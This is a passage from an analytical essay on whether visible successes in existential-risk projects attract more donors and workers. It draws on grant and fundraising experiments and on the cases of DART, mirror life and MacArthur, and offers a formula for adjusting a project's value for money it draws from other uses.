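Of the scientists who narrowly won the first grant, 26 per cent later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10 per cent of those who narrowly missed it. After eight years, the winners had received an average of about €180,000 more in later grants. They were also more likely to become full professors (28 per cent, compared with 19 per cent of the narrow losers). Yet publications and citations did not jump at the cut-off, so better research does not seem to explain the gap. The first grant may have impressed later reviewers, and may also have given winners time to write better proposals.

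Part of the gap came from the applicants themselves, because 59 per cent of the narrow winners applied for a mid-career grant and only 40 per cent of the narrow losers did. Among those who applied, the success rates were therefore about 44 and 25 per cent. If the winners had applied as often as they did but succeeded only at the losers' rate, about 15 per cent of them would have won a grant:

0.59 × 0.25 ≈ 0.15

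By this division, 5 of the 16 percentage points come from applying more often, and the other 11 come from succeeding more often once they applied.

Other researchers later repeated the comparison at six funders in Europe and North America, using about 110,000 applications. In the raw data, 26 per cent of scientists with early funding later won more, compared with 15 per cent of those without. Among applicants near the cut-off, the figures were 20 and 18 per cent, and the researchers put the probability that early funding had no positive effect for this group at about 9 per cent. Any remaining effect came mainly from winners applying more often, and reviewers did not consistently give their later proposals higher scores.

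The replication covers far more funders, but most had no strict cut-off, so its narrow winners and losers may have been slightly less alike than the Dutch ones. Together, the two results suggest that the Dutch effect was unusually large. They are also a reason for caution about less careful comparisons. If existential-risk projects with an early win go on to raise more money, much of the difference may be due to good teams that would have raised it anyway.

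Reviewers also learn very little from a narrow win, since the loser was almost as good. A funder could learn more from a convincing test of a shelter, so the test could have a larger effect, but the funder would be responding to evidence rather than to the status of having won.

### What donors do with evidence

Dean Karlan and Daniel Wood directly tested how donors respond to evidence by adding research on the effectiveness of a charity's aid to some of its fundraising letters. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials of ways to reduce poverty, summarises the results in *Donor Response to Aid Effectiveness in a Direct Mail Fundraising Experiment*. Infrequent donors did not change their giving significantly, perhaps because they were less likely to read the letter. Among frequent donors, the evidence seems to have encouraged those who had made larger gifts and put off those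 who had made smaller ones.

The researchers proposed that larger donors care more about what their money achieves. For smaller donors, an analytical passage may distract from the emotional story that usually prompts a gift. This explanation for the difference between the two groups is plausible but remains a hypothesis, and even the larger donors were people giving by post, not foundations.

Many donors will not look for evidence even when it is cheap. *Evaluation-aversion and obstacles to considering charity impact*, a review of research on this reluctance, describes an experiment by the economist Clair Null in which people divided a gift among three development charities. One charity would receive $3 for every dollar they gave it, and the other two would receive $1.50. The donors didn't know which charity had the higher rate, but they could find out by giving up $5 of their gift.

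A donor who split $30 equally among the charities without knowing which had the best match would bring them $90: her own $30, $30 in matching funds for the best-matched charity and $15 for each of the others. If she paid $5 to find out and gave the remaining $25 to the best-matched charity, it would receive $100. Buying the information would have been worthwhile in this sense for 84 per cent of participants, but only 40 per cent were willing to do so. Null found that some people had not fully understood the choice, so not everyone who declined was indifferent to the result.

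The same review describes a laboratory experiment in which Metzger and Günther offered to sell participants information about the charity they might support. About 57 per cent of participants gave money, but only 29 per cent of those who could buy information bought it. Demand was lowest for information on the aid's impact, at 22 per cent, and highest for information on who would receive the aid, at 38 per cent. People who had declined to buy the information hardly changed their donations when they got it for free.

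In *Crowdfunding scientific research*, Sauermann, Franzoni and Shafi (2019) analysed more than 700 campaigns on a website where scientists ask the public for money, and found that students and junior researchers succeeded more often than senior scientists. The study was observational, and juniors may differ in what they ask for or whom they know. Still, if a long record of achievement mattered most to these donors, one would expect senior scientists to succeed more often.

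Schubert and Caviola (2024) write in *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind* that most people favour causes they find personally meaningful, even after learning that other causes do more good. Only a few are attracted both to helping distant strangers and to doing so as effectively as possible. Schubert and Caviola suggest that effective altruists might do well to approach these people first.

Most of the public, then, is unlikely to treat a success as evidence. The success might instead make an abstract danger feel real, in which case a photograph of a family inside a shelter could raise more money than the results of the filter test. A team that wants both small donors and donors who respond to evidence would need to present the same success in two ways, and the version for small donors could contain almost no information about whether existential risk had fallen.

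### A credible name

A donor who does not want to study the evidence can rely on someone who has. Karlan and List (2020) tested this in *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations* with TechnoServe, a poverty charity. J-PAL reports that 52,988 past donors received a letter saying that another donor would add $2 for every $1 they gave. Some letters identified that donor as the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation, and the rest called the donor anonymous.

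The letters with the foundation's name raised more money. The matching offer was the same in every letter, so the difference must have come from the name. The effect was greatest among people who had already given to other poverty charities that the foundation supported. Karlan and List argued that the name worked as a sign of quality, and cited two more fundraising experiments and a survey experiment in support. They did not rule out other explanations. People may also enjoy being associated with a famous donor, which has little to do with the charity's quality.

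They also compared letters that offered a match with letters that did not. According to J-PAL, the match raised the share of people who gave by 80 per cent. The share without a match was only 0.5 per cent, so the gain was about four more gifts for every thousand letters. The size of the average gift did not change.

A match makes each gift go further, and it is also evidence that somebody with money believes in the charity. *Testing consumer theory* explains that the Bavarian State Opera's 2006 appeal for a youth project was designed to account for this second effect. The opera wrote to more than 25,000 people to test different kinds of match. Everyone, including those offered no match, read that a generous donor had already promised support (€60,000 in the letter without a match), so differences between the groups could not be due to the mere existence of a large donor.

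An endorsement can sometimes attract support to an existential risk project before the project has achieved anything. If a respected foundation announces that it is paying for a shelter, other donors may respond to the announcement, and the completed shelter should be credited only with any further response it produces. An endorsement is only as informative as the endorser's own research. A funder who backs a project because it looks good to the public adds no evidence, even if the funder's name then persuades the public.

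### Bad news

A team that tries for a win may fail, so the response to failure matters too. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment in which Muchnik and colleagues randomly gave each of more than 100,000 comments on a website a positive vote, a negative vote or no vote. A positive vote led later users to vote for the comment more often. A negative vote attracted more negative votes but even more positive ones, so those comments ended up no worse off than the ones the researchers left alone.

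This is less reassuring about donors than it looks, because the users could read each comment and judge for themselves whether it deserved the bad mark. Few donors can judge a failed filter test for themselves. They are more like people on Kickstarter who learn that the site has suspended a campaign for fraud and have to decide whether to trust the others.

*Disentangling Crowdfunding from Fraudfunding* estimates that even campaigns not accused of fraud lost about $1,000 in pledges if they started around the time of such a suspension, compared with an average of roughly $11,000. The loss in money paid was greater, because Kickstarter passes on pledges only when a campaign reaches its target, and fewer campaigns did.

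Fraud is a poor guide to how donors respond to honest failure, because a team that publishes a disappointing result shows that it tells the truth, and donors may trust it more for that. The Kickstarter estimate still bears on whether signalling value is positive or negative, because it shows that one project's disgrace can reduce funding for neighbouring projects. A field that hopes to share the credit for one team's success should therefore expect to share some of the blame when a team is disgraced.

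### Keeping workers and attracting them

Success can also affect whether people keep working. In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, researchers gave awards at random to some of the most productive 1 per cent of Wikipedia's volunteer editors. Over the next 90 days, editors with and without awards both did less than before, as one would expect of people picked at a high point. But the median editor with an award did 60 per cent more than the median editor without one. Of the 19 editors who stopped, only five had received an award.

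The Dutch scientists behaved similarly. Bol and colleagues found that narrow losers applied for fewer grants than winners, but had not left academia or moved abroad more often. The researchers suggested telling unsuccessful applicants how close they had come, so that good candidates would not think it hopeless to try again.

These results support a narrower claim than the third premise makes. They show that recognition can keep people going who are already doing the work, and that a near miss can discourage them. The commenter on the shelter weekend hoped instead that one team's success would bring in people from outside. An editor who makes a few more changes to Wikipedia also gives up much less than an engineer who leaves her job to build shelters.

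An audience member at Clatterbuck's talk gave a hint of the wider effect by remarking that many effective altruists first joined because of global health. The field's many visible successes may have attracted them. But global health is also a more familiar cause than existential risk, and people might have started there even if its results had been hard to see. To separate these explanations, one would want to compare how many people entered a field after a success with how many entered a similar field that had none. Asking recruits why they joined would help less, because people often do not know what they would have done otherwise.

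A team has some reason to value a success that no outsider hears about, because it may help retain workers. If finishing a prototype persuades two tired engineers to stay another year, the estimate of the project's effects should include their work that year. It should also include the chance that they will leave if the prototype fails.

### When a few funders provide most of the money

Most of these experiments measured the average behaviour of hundreds or thousands of people who each gave a small sum or clicked a button. Work on existential risk depends on a handful of large funders, so their behaviour matters most.

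People who allocate money in an official role may pay more attention to evidence than ordinary donors do. In a study by Berman and colleagues, described in *Evaluation-aversion and obstacles to considering charity impact*, participants chose which of three medical research departments should receive money. Some imagined being ordinary donors, and others imagined being the research centre's president. The cancer department had the most obvious appeal but the lowest effectiveness rating, and the arthritis department had the highest rating. Both groups took account of the ratings, but participants in the president's role chose highly rated departments more often. When there were no ratings, the role made no significant difference.

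The participants were only imagining, and no money changed hands. But the result fits the behaviour of Karlan and Wood's larger donors, and the ordinary expectation that people who manage money for others have to justify how they use it. Programme staff at a foundation are in roughly that position.

A funder can pay close attention to evidence and still not respond to a public success. Large funders often see a team's plans, test results and setbacks months before anyone announces a success. If a funder's staff already believe that the shelter works, they learn nothing new from the announcement, and their credence should not change. A success that would surprise outsiders may therefore not change the views of the field's main supporters.

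Even so, a small chance of influencing one of them can outweigh a large response from the public. Suppose news of a win brings in four more gifts per thousand letters, as the match did for TechnoServe. If a charity sends 100,000 letters and the average gift is $50, the news raises

100,000 × 0.004 × $50 = $20,000

If a foundation that gives away $100 million a year moves 1 per cent of it to existential risk, the field gains $1 million a year. A 2 per cent chance of causing that move is worth as much in expected dollars as the whole mailing. The foundation's grant may also lead smaller donors to give, as the Gates name did.

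The average response of 50,000 people is a poor guide to what one foundation will do. Its decision may depend on a board member's interests, a fixed annual budget or a disagreement about strategy that no demonstration would settle. With so few funders, it makes more sense for a team to ask a foundation's staff, before starting, which results would change their next grant and by how much. Their answer may be wrong, but if they say that no likely result would make a difference, the team should not use an experiment on Kickstarter to argue that one would.

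## What followed two successes and one disappointment

The Kickstarter researchers used donations to give projects a success at random, but nobody can do that for a space agency or a foundation. To see how large funders respond, one has to look at single cases and ask what would have happened anyway. Three recent cases from fields that work on catastrophic risk are a test of asteroid deflection, a warning about mirror bacteria, and a foundation's decision to stop funding work on nuclear weapons.

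### An asteroid that threatened nobody

In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Dimorphos posed no threat to Earth. The mission, called DART, tested whether a collision could change an asteroid's path. The spacecraft weighed 550 kilograms and cost $314 million, according to Live Science.

Before the impact, NASA had defined success as changing Dimorphos's orbital period by at least 73 seconds. The impact shortened it from 11 hours and 55 minutes to 11 hours and 23 minutes, give or take about two minutes. The 32-minute change was roughly 26 times the minimum. Northern Arizona University's *New data from DART mission show a 33-minute change in asteroid orbit* describes a later study that put the change at 33 minutes and suggested that debris thrown off by the impact had given the asteroid a significant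 extra push.

This success is about as believable as a demonstration can make it, because NASA set the target in advance and SpaceNews reported that two groups analysed the telescope data in different ways and reached the same answer. The result is also unusually close to the final goal. Pushing a dangerous asteroid off a collision course would prevent the impact, so nobody would need to estimate whether survivors would have enough to eat.

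The target was easy to meet, though. Models had predicted a change of between a few minutes and several tens of minutes, so a direct hit was almost certain to pass. The experts learned more from the size of the change, which was at the upper end of their predictions. The test also covered only deflection, which is possible only if someone has already found the asteroid, preferably years ahead.

If DART's success in September 2022 attracted money, planetary-defence budgets should have grown faster afterwards than they otherwise would have. But the steepest growth came earlier. NASA spent about $4 million on the search for near-Earth objects in 2009, and its planetary-defence budget had reached about $150 million by 2019. Part of that money paid for DART, so the budget helped to produce the success.

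DART may have made NEO Surveyor, a space telescope for finding dangerous asteroids, harder to cancel, but the ordinary course of the project explains NASA's decision to build it well enough. NASA had been working on the telescope for years, and Congress had told the agency in 2005 to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across. Early in 2022 the White House proposed cutting the telescope's funding and delaying its launch by two years, to 2028. In December, a little over two months after DART's impact, NASA approved full development at a cost of about $1.2 billion and kept the later launch date.

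European governments agreed in 2019, before DART hit Dimorphos, to pay for the European Space Agency's Hera mission, which launched in October 2024 and is on its way to inspect the asteroid. They approved another mission, Ramses, in November 2025, so DART could have influenced that decision. But Ramses also had a fixed deadline, because it is meant to accompany the asteroid Apophis as it passes close to Earth in April 2029. Governments had also been alarmed early in 2025, when astronomers briefly put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 at about 3 per cent.

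DART therefore deserves little credit for the funding of the main missions that followed it. It may deserve some for Ramses and for protecting NEO Surveyor from further cuts, but the timing alone cannot show this. A small response is unsurprising, because the governments that pay for planetary defence had already decided it was worth doing, and their advisers had expected that hitting an asteroid would deflect it.

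### The warning about mirror life

In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* (December 2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues urged the world not to create mirror bacteria, which the proposed shelters are meant to keep out. The 38 authors worked in nine countries, including China, India and Brazil. Two of them later wrote in Think Global Health that the group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. Some of the 38 had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves.

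They recommended that nobody be allowed to do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and that funders say they will not support it. They also wanted to stop production of certain components, such as a complete mirror genome. They proposed no new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

People in effective altruism have described the result as a major success, although one thought it might be too early to call it a win.

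#### How the warning came about

The work began long before the publicity. Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, traces it to around 2016, when researchers at Open Philanthropy began compiling files on catastrophic biological risks. In 2019 Open Philanthropy began supporting Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose biosecurity research included mirror life. That year the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to scientists who wanted to build mirror cells.

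Esvelt took his worries to the microbiologist David Relman over dinner in February 2022, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists, who could not reassure him either. Through late 2023 and early 2024, a growing group tried to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. John Glass, who had worked on synthetic cells for much of two decades, said he felt ill as he went through the arguments. Before publishing, members of the group briefed the White House, the United Nations and the British and Singaporean governments, among others.

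#### What followed

The table lists some of the main responses.

| Date | Response |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | After a meeting at Asilomar, California, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers sign a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks |
| June 2025 | The Institut Pasteur in Paris hosts an international conference |
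| October 2025 | UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, adds mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse |
| November 2025 | Renaissance Philanthropy, an American organisation, explains why it will not fund work towards mirror organisms |
| By February 2026 | UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommends a precautionary worldwide moratorium |
| March 2026 | The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board publishes a brief on the risks |

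The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a large funder of science, also announced that it would not pay for research leading to a mirror microorganism. In spring 2025 the two signatories knew of no scientist who still had the long-term goal of creating mirror life.

Nearly all of this is voluntary. A recommendation from a UNESCO committee does not bind laboratories, and the British guidance only adds the subject to a list. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) quotes Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, who was disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not imposed an immediate moratorium.

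New people did join the work. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's Mirror Life Policy Working Group is preparing recommendations for governments and scientific institutions. Only five of its 34 listed members signed the original warning. The others include arms-control experts, public-health officials and several Chinese scientists. The secretariat comes from the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a charity that some of the scientists helped to found and whose funders include Coefficient Giving and Sloan. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had already funded work on the problem for years, so Sloan's support is better evidence that the campaign attracted new money.

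#### Who disagreed

Some scientists think the danger is too remote to justify the alarm. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image molecules, told Ornes that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He wants to keep working towards a mirror ribosome, which would let researchers produce mirror proteins more efficiently. Kate Adamala, who co-wrote the warning, would stop short of building one because she thinks the path from a mirror ribosome to a living cell would be fairly straightforward.

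Andrew Ellington, a biologist at the University of Texas, doubts the threat. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he says that a mirror bacterium would be at a severe competitive disadvantage and would not survive well. Other critics point out that some sugars called glycans already exist in both left- and right-handed forms, and that the immune system can recognise both. Ireland reports simulations suggesting that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but describes the evidence that the bacteria could escape the immune system as less certain. Fady's centre wants to fund experiments on immune escape, which researchers could do without making any mirror organism.

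If Ellington is right, the campaign persuaded people to give up something that would not have hurt them. In that case, its direct value is close to zero, no matter how many institutions responded.

#### How much credit the campaign deserves

Similar warnings had appeared before. In 1992 a group writing in *Science* pointed out that mirror organisms would be naturally immune to attack by normal life, and in 2010 *Wired* raised the possibility that such an organism could destroy life as we know it. Funders in America, China and Europe still went on to support mirror biology, so it is hard to believe that several funders would have turned against mirror organisms in 2025 without the new campaign.

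The main rival explanation is that the science had changed. By 2024 chemists could make much larger mirror molecules, and biologists had come closer to building a cell from non-living parts. These advances made an old warning more plausible, and another group might have issued it a few years later. The campaign may therefore have only brought forward a response that would have happened anyway. Mirror bacteria are probably 10 to 30 years away, so responding a few years earlier could be valuable or make no difference.

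Earlier plans also explain part of the activity. Adamala and colleagues announced in their warning that they would convene discussions in 2025, so the conferences are not evidence that success attracted unexpected helpers.

Most of the response also counts as direct value. A foundation that refuses to fund mirror bacteria is reacting to the danger the scientists described, and the purpose of the project was to get funders to refuse. The campaign's success would have signalling value only if it persuaded donors that other work on existential risk was worth supporting, and there is little evidence yet that it has.

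It is also unclear how far they should. The campaign had several advantages that other projects may lack. The technology did not exist, few people wanted to build it, and its supporters could get most of the benefits by other means. Suppose a donor gives a 20 per cent chance that work on existential risk is generally tractable. She thinks a campaign with these advantages had a 60 per cent chance of getting this far if such work is tractable, and a 40 per cent chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises her odds from 1:4 to 1.5:4 and her credence to about 27 per cent. The gain is real but too small to persuade a newcomer who gives only when her credence reaches 50 per cent.

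### MacArthur leaves the nuclear field

The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation had supported work on nuclear security since the 1980s. MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* reports that this support totalled $460 million over three decades, in addition to about $100 million that the foundation spent between 2015 and 2020 on a programme it called a Big Bet. The programme aimed to end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium for weapons and to eliminate existing stocks. In 2021 the foundation announced that it would leave the field after a final set of grants worth $30 million.

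#### Small wins without a clear path

MacArthur's programme aimed for the treaties, norms and institutions that govern nuclear weapons to be stable by 2025, and for countries to have negotiated an agreement on weapons material by 2030. *Nuclear Challenges* (Gienapp, Chew et al., 2020), an independent evaluation that the foundation commissioned, examined whether the work was on course. By June 2020 MacArthur had made 228 grants to 88 organisations, totalling $100.8 million.

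The evaluators found several small successes. Grantees had helped to close a plutonium facility in South Carolina and had contributed to an American decision to fund research on running submarines on uranium unsuitable for weapons. They had helped to develop options for Japan's surplus plutonium and for long-term storage in Finland. They had also kept diplomatic contacts open while relations between governments deteriorated.

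But Gienapp and colleagues found no clear "line of sight" from these national successes to stability by 2025 or a worldwide agreement by 2030. The system of treaties was considerably weaker than when the programme began, partly because the United States had left the nuclear deal with Iran and a treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles. A proposed treaty to end the production of weapons material had stalled.

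So the disappointment came despite several marginal wins. These did not keep MacArthur in the field, because the foundation judged them by whether they led to its final goals. A funder that pays attention to evidence can be expected to do this, so a completed project will not necessarily reassure it.

Gienapp and colleagues thought the grantees had slowed the decline, but a funder who compares 2015 with 2020 sees only that the treaties got weaker.

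#### Why the foundation left

The MacArthur Foundation's *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* gives lack of progress as the reason for the foundation's departure. After a long review, the foundation did not see how it could reach its ambitious goals within the time it had allowed. This is unusually direct evidence, since funders seldom explain a departure so plainly.

There are other explanations. MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* points out that Big Bets are time-limited by design, so the programme would have ended at some point even if it had gone well. The evaluators also blamed part of the poor progress on the Trump administration's hostility to agreements that earlier governments had negotiated. A foundation might reasonably conclude that its grantees were capable but had no chance of success in that period.

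In a summary, the MacArthur Foundation adds that the evaluation was one of several inputs to the decision, and warns that applying the findings to the wider nuclear field, or to the grantees' work in general, would misuse the report. The evaluators tested one strategy against one timetable, so its failure is only weak evidence that work on nuclear risk is intractable.

According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), the programme ended earlier than planned, following the review of late 2020. The lack of visible progress therefore most likely brought forward a departure that would have come eventually.

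#### A third of the money

In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) estimated private funding for nuclear issues at about $47 million a year, of which MacArthur had given about $15 million. She expected Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on existential risk among other causes, to bring in about $10 million a year. That would leave a gap of $5 million after 2023, or about 11 per cent of the field's money.

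Ruhl (2023), in *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, gave a much gloomier figure, saying that without new funders the field would lose the whole $15 million, a fall of 32 per cent. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had also collapsed in late 2022, along with a foundation that had made a large grant partly to support nuclear grantmaking. This second loss had nothing to do with progress on nuclear weapons, but anyone who compared only the field's total funding before and after MacArthur's decision could easily mistake it for part of the same response.

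These were projections, whereas the 2024 evaluation, based on interviews with 68 people, describes what grantees experienced. MacArthur had given $12.8 million to ten organisations that it regarded as the field's infrastructure, partly so they could look for other donors. Nearly half found some replacement money, but most of the ten worried they could not carry on as before. A few grantees in another part of the programme had noticed that women and people of colour new to the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. By February 2024, Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding* was reporting that this field faced the most acute difficulties of those MacArthur was leaving.

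#### What the lack of progress cost

How much of the loss was due to the lack of progress depends on how long MacArthur would otherwise have stayed. Suppose it would have kept giving $15 million a year until 2025, the date of its first main goal. It would then have spent $75 million from 2021 onwards instead of the final $30 million, so the disappointing review cost the field $45 million. If MacArthur would have stayed until 2030, the cost was $120 million. If it would have left at the end of 2023 anyway, the cost was $15 million.

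All three figures leave out how other donors responded, and one donor's departure can be a reason for another to give more. The best projects that MacArthur used to fund may now lack money, so the next donor's gift can achieve more than before. Toma called the departure a pivotal moment for anyone who wanted to reshape the field, and Ruhl also thought that new donors would have unusual influence. This should persuade a donor who believes that MacArthur left because of its own deadline, but a donor who believes that MacArthur discovered the work could not succeed should stay away.

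## Putting signalling value into the calculation

MacArthur stopped giving about $15 million a year to nuclear security but kept making grants for other purposes, so how much the world lost depends on what the foundation did with the money instead. Likewise, when a success attracts money and workers, the argument's fourth premise, that the response of donors and workers lowers existential risk, is true only if their money and labour reduce the risk more in their new use than in their old one.

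### The formula

The total value of a project, V, is its direct value plus the value of the resource response, which is the change in money and labour once people learn how the project went. For money,

V = D + R × (v<sub>new</sub> − v<sub>old</sub>)

D is the direct value in basis points, and R is the expected response in dollars. The term v<sub>new</sub> is the reduction in risk that a dollar buys where the donor now sends it, and v<sub>old</sub> is the reduction it would have bought where she would otherwise have sent it. R has to cover failure as well as success:

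R = d × (P(win) × R<sub>win</sub> + P(failure) × R<sub>failure</sub>)

The part in brackets, S, is the expected change in giving, summed over all donors. The factor d is a discount for delay, because money that arrives in 2040 cannot prevent a catastrophe in 2035.

For example, a project has an even chance of a win. A win would bring in $320 million and a failure would drive away $70 million, and the change would come some years from now, when a dollar does 80 per cent as much good as it does today. Then

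R = 0.8 × (0.5 × 320 − 0.5 × 70) = $100 million

If a win attracts one group of donors and a failure drives away another, the two groups' money will have different alternative uses. The funder should then estimate each group's response separately and add the results.

The value of the new use should be based on what the next dollar would achieve, which is often less than the average. GiveWell (2021) illustrates the difference with an imagined plan to distribute bednets. The first $1 million goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves 200 lives at $5,000 each. Another $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves 250 lives at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700, but a donor who gives after the first million pays $8,000 per life saved. The same applies to money that follows a win, because existing funders have already paid for the projects they think are best.

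### A bunker

We can try the formula with figures from an EA Forum discussion of a bunker much more elaborate than the inflatable room for mirror bacteria. Someone working on refuges estimated that the bunker would cost between $200 million and $20 billion in total, including about 20 years of operation. The range is wide partly because nobody had settled how to power the bunker, whether to protect its air intakes from attackers, or how people would change the filters from inside.

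A commenter turned this into an estimate of cost-effectiveness. Superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records of prediction, had put the chance of extinction from a biological cause between 2023 and 2100 at 0.01 per cent. The commenter scaled this down to 0.00269 per cent for 2031 to 2050, when the bunker would operate, and supposed that the bunker would halve it:

0.5 × 0.00269% = 0.00135%, or about 0.13 bp

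For the cost, the commenter used $398 million, which gives 0.338 bp per $1 billion.

That cost is close to the bottom of the range because the commenter wanted the average reduction in risk per dollar, and so averaged 1/cost rather than cost. This gives most weight to the cases where the bunker turns out cheap. It suits a funder who has a fixed sum to spend and will buy as much bunker as it can. A funder who promises to finish one bunker whatever the price should use the average cost, about $10 billion on the same assumptions. The bunker then reduces risk by only 0.013 bp per $1 billion, 25 times less.

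The commenter thought even 0.338 was much too high, for a different reason. They believed that the superforecasters had overestimated the risk of extinction from nuclear war by a factor of a million, and guessed that they had overestimated the biological risk too. They also doubted that human extinction by disease would permanently end intelligent life on Earth. In an earlier calculation about asteroids, they had assumed that a species as capable as humans would take 132 million years on average to evolve again, and that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion. The chance that no such species appears in time is then

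e<sup>−1000/132</sup> ≈ 0.0005, or about 0.05 per cent

Neither reason is decisive. A mistake about nuclear war would not show that the same people were wrong about disease. There is little evidence for the figure of 132 million years, since we know of only one time that a species like ours has evolved. Human extinction is an existential catastrophe on the usual definition even if another such species evolves later, so the evolutionary argument is about how bad extinction would be.

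The calculation now adds the expected response of $100 million, treating the 0.13 bp as an average over success and failure. We assume the money goes to work that lowers existential risk by 1 bp per $1 billion. The further reduction in risk depends on where the money came from.

| Old use of the $100 million | Value of old use, per $1 billion | Signalling value | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to do with existential risk | 0 bp | 0.10 bp | 0.23 bp |
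| Slightly worse work on existential risk | 0.8 bp | 0.02 bp | 0.15 bp |
| Slightly better work on existential risk | 1.2 bp | −0.02 bp | 0.11 bp |

In the bottom row the bunker succeeds in attracting money and does harm by it, because donors leave something better.

Even on the top row's figures, the bunker is not justified. If the bunker's funder could have spent the $398 million on the same work as the new donors, the risk would have fallen by about 0.40 bp. The expected response would have to reach about $264 million, all of it from outside the field, for the bunker to be as good a use of the money.

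### Displaced money

People who influence others' giving often take credit for the whole amount. abrahamrowe (2025) argues in *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual* that they should take credit only for the improvement. In one example, an adviser persuades a donor in effective altruism to move $1 million from work that produces 95 units of value per dollar to work that produces 105. In another, the adviser persuades a conventional foundation to move $1 million from work that produces nothing to work that produces 10 units per dollar. Each move adds 10 million units, although the second project produces less than a tenth as much value per dollar as the first.

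This favours wins that impress people outside the field. With the figures used for the bunker, $20 million from donors who had never supported work on existential risk is worth as much as $100 million from donors who had been funding the slightly worse work. But outsiders are harder to persuade. A fundraiser with ten years' experience replied to the post that conventional donors give for complicated personal and institutional reasons, and that winning new ones can take years and fails far more often than it succeeds. So v<sub>old</sub> tends to be lowest for the donors who respond least, and one should estimate v<sub>old</sub> and the size of the response together.

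#### How GiveWell adjusts for other funders

GiveWell has had to quantify the same problem. It uses "leverage" for a charity's influence on how others spend, and "funging" (from fungibility) for the displacement of money that would have come from elsewhere. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) explains its method with a charity that buys magic pills for $5,000. The purchase causes the government to spend another $5,000 distributing the pills, which save 1,000 lives. The government would otherwise have used its money to save 250 lives. GiveWell has treated such cases in three ways over the years.

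| Method | Cost counted | Lives counted | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all costs equally (2011) | $10,000 | 1,000 | $10.00 |
| Count half of the government's cost (2014–16) | $7,500 | 1,000 | $7.50 |
| Count the charity's cost only, and subtract the lives the government would have saved (from 2017) | $5,000 | 750 | $6.67 |

The method in the bottom row is the formula for V in another form. The government's $5,000 corresponds to the response, and the 250 lives to that money's previous use.

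Displacement can change a ranking a good deal. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) compares a programme of preventive malaria medicine in two places. In the Nigerian state of Sokoto, GiveWell thought there was a 20 per cent chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would pay if it did not. In Togo, it put the chance at 65 per cent. It valued a dollar of displaced money from one of them, the Global Fund, at about 14 per cent of a dollar spent on the programme. If that figure holds for both funders, each dollar GiveWell gives is worth the following share of its face value:

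Sokoto: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 0.83

Togo: 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.14 ≈ 0.44

So displacement alone would make Togo about half as good as Sokoto. Overall, GiveWell estimated Togo at 11 times the value of giving people cash and Sokoto at 30 times, so other differences between the two places must account for the rest of the gap.

A reader asked whether GiveWell was making up these probabilities. A staff member answered that they were subjective guesses, but that GiveWell had occasionally checked how often other funders paid for programmes it had turned down. Funders of work on existential risk could do the same with applications they reject. They can observe whether another funder pays for a project, unlike the project's effect on the risk itself.

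GiveWell does not put a number on the value of a demonstration. In 2018 it thought that philanthropy's best role was plausibly to show that new projects work so that governments later take them over, but it found this too difficult to model, so it used judgement to take the possibility into account. In 2017 it had given No Lean Season, a new programme, more money than the cost-effectiveness figures alone would have justified, partly because a demonstration might affect long-run funding. GiveWell found the effect too difficult to model even in a field with trials, prices and death rates, so any figure for the same effect in existential risk work is likely to be very rough.

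### Checking the response

A rough figure can still be checked for mistakes, and a common one is to give every project the signalling value of the first success. Take the proportional donor, who gives $10 million times her credence. If she sees three successes, each independent and as informative as the one described earlier, her credence rises from 0.2 to 0.6, then 0.9, then 0.98. The first success raises her giving by $4 million, the second by $3 million and the third by only $0.8 million. Real successes are rarely independent, and a second shelter by the same team would add less than $3 million.

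A very sceptical donor is an exception. If she starts at a credence of 0.02, the first win adds $0.9 million and the second adds $3.1 million. But her gains eventually shrink too, because her credence has an upper limit. A funder choosing ten projects at once should estimate the response to the whole set, because adding up ten first wins greatly overstates the total.

#### What the same money costs to raise

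If an ordinary fundraiser could raise the same $100 million, the bunker's ability to attract it is worth no more than the fundraiser would cost. One fundraiser, Giving What We Can, encourages people to pledge at least 10 per cent of their income to highly effective charities. Its *2025 Impact evaluation* estimates that the organisation caused $16 million in donations in 2025 at a cost of $2.3 million, or about $7 for every dollar spent. At that rate, raising $100 million would cost about $14 million. The bunker's signalling would then be worth $14 million to its funder, reducing the bunker's effective price from $398 million to $384 million.

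*Giving multiplier of Giving What We Can* re-estimates the organisation's results for 2023 and 2024 and puts the return at 8.3 to 9.2. That would lower the ceiling to $11 or $12 million.

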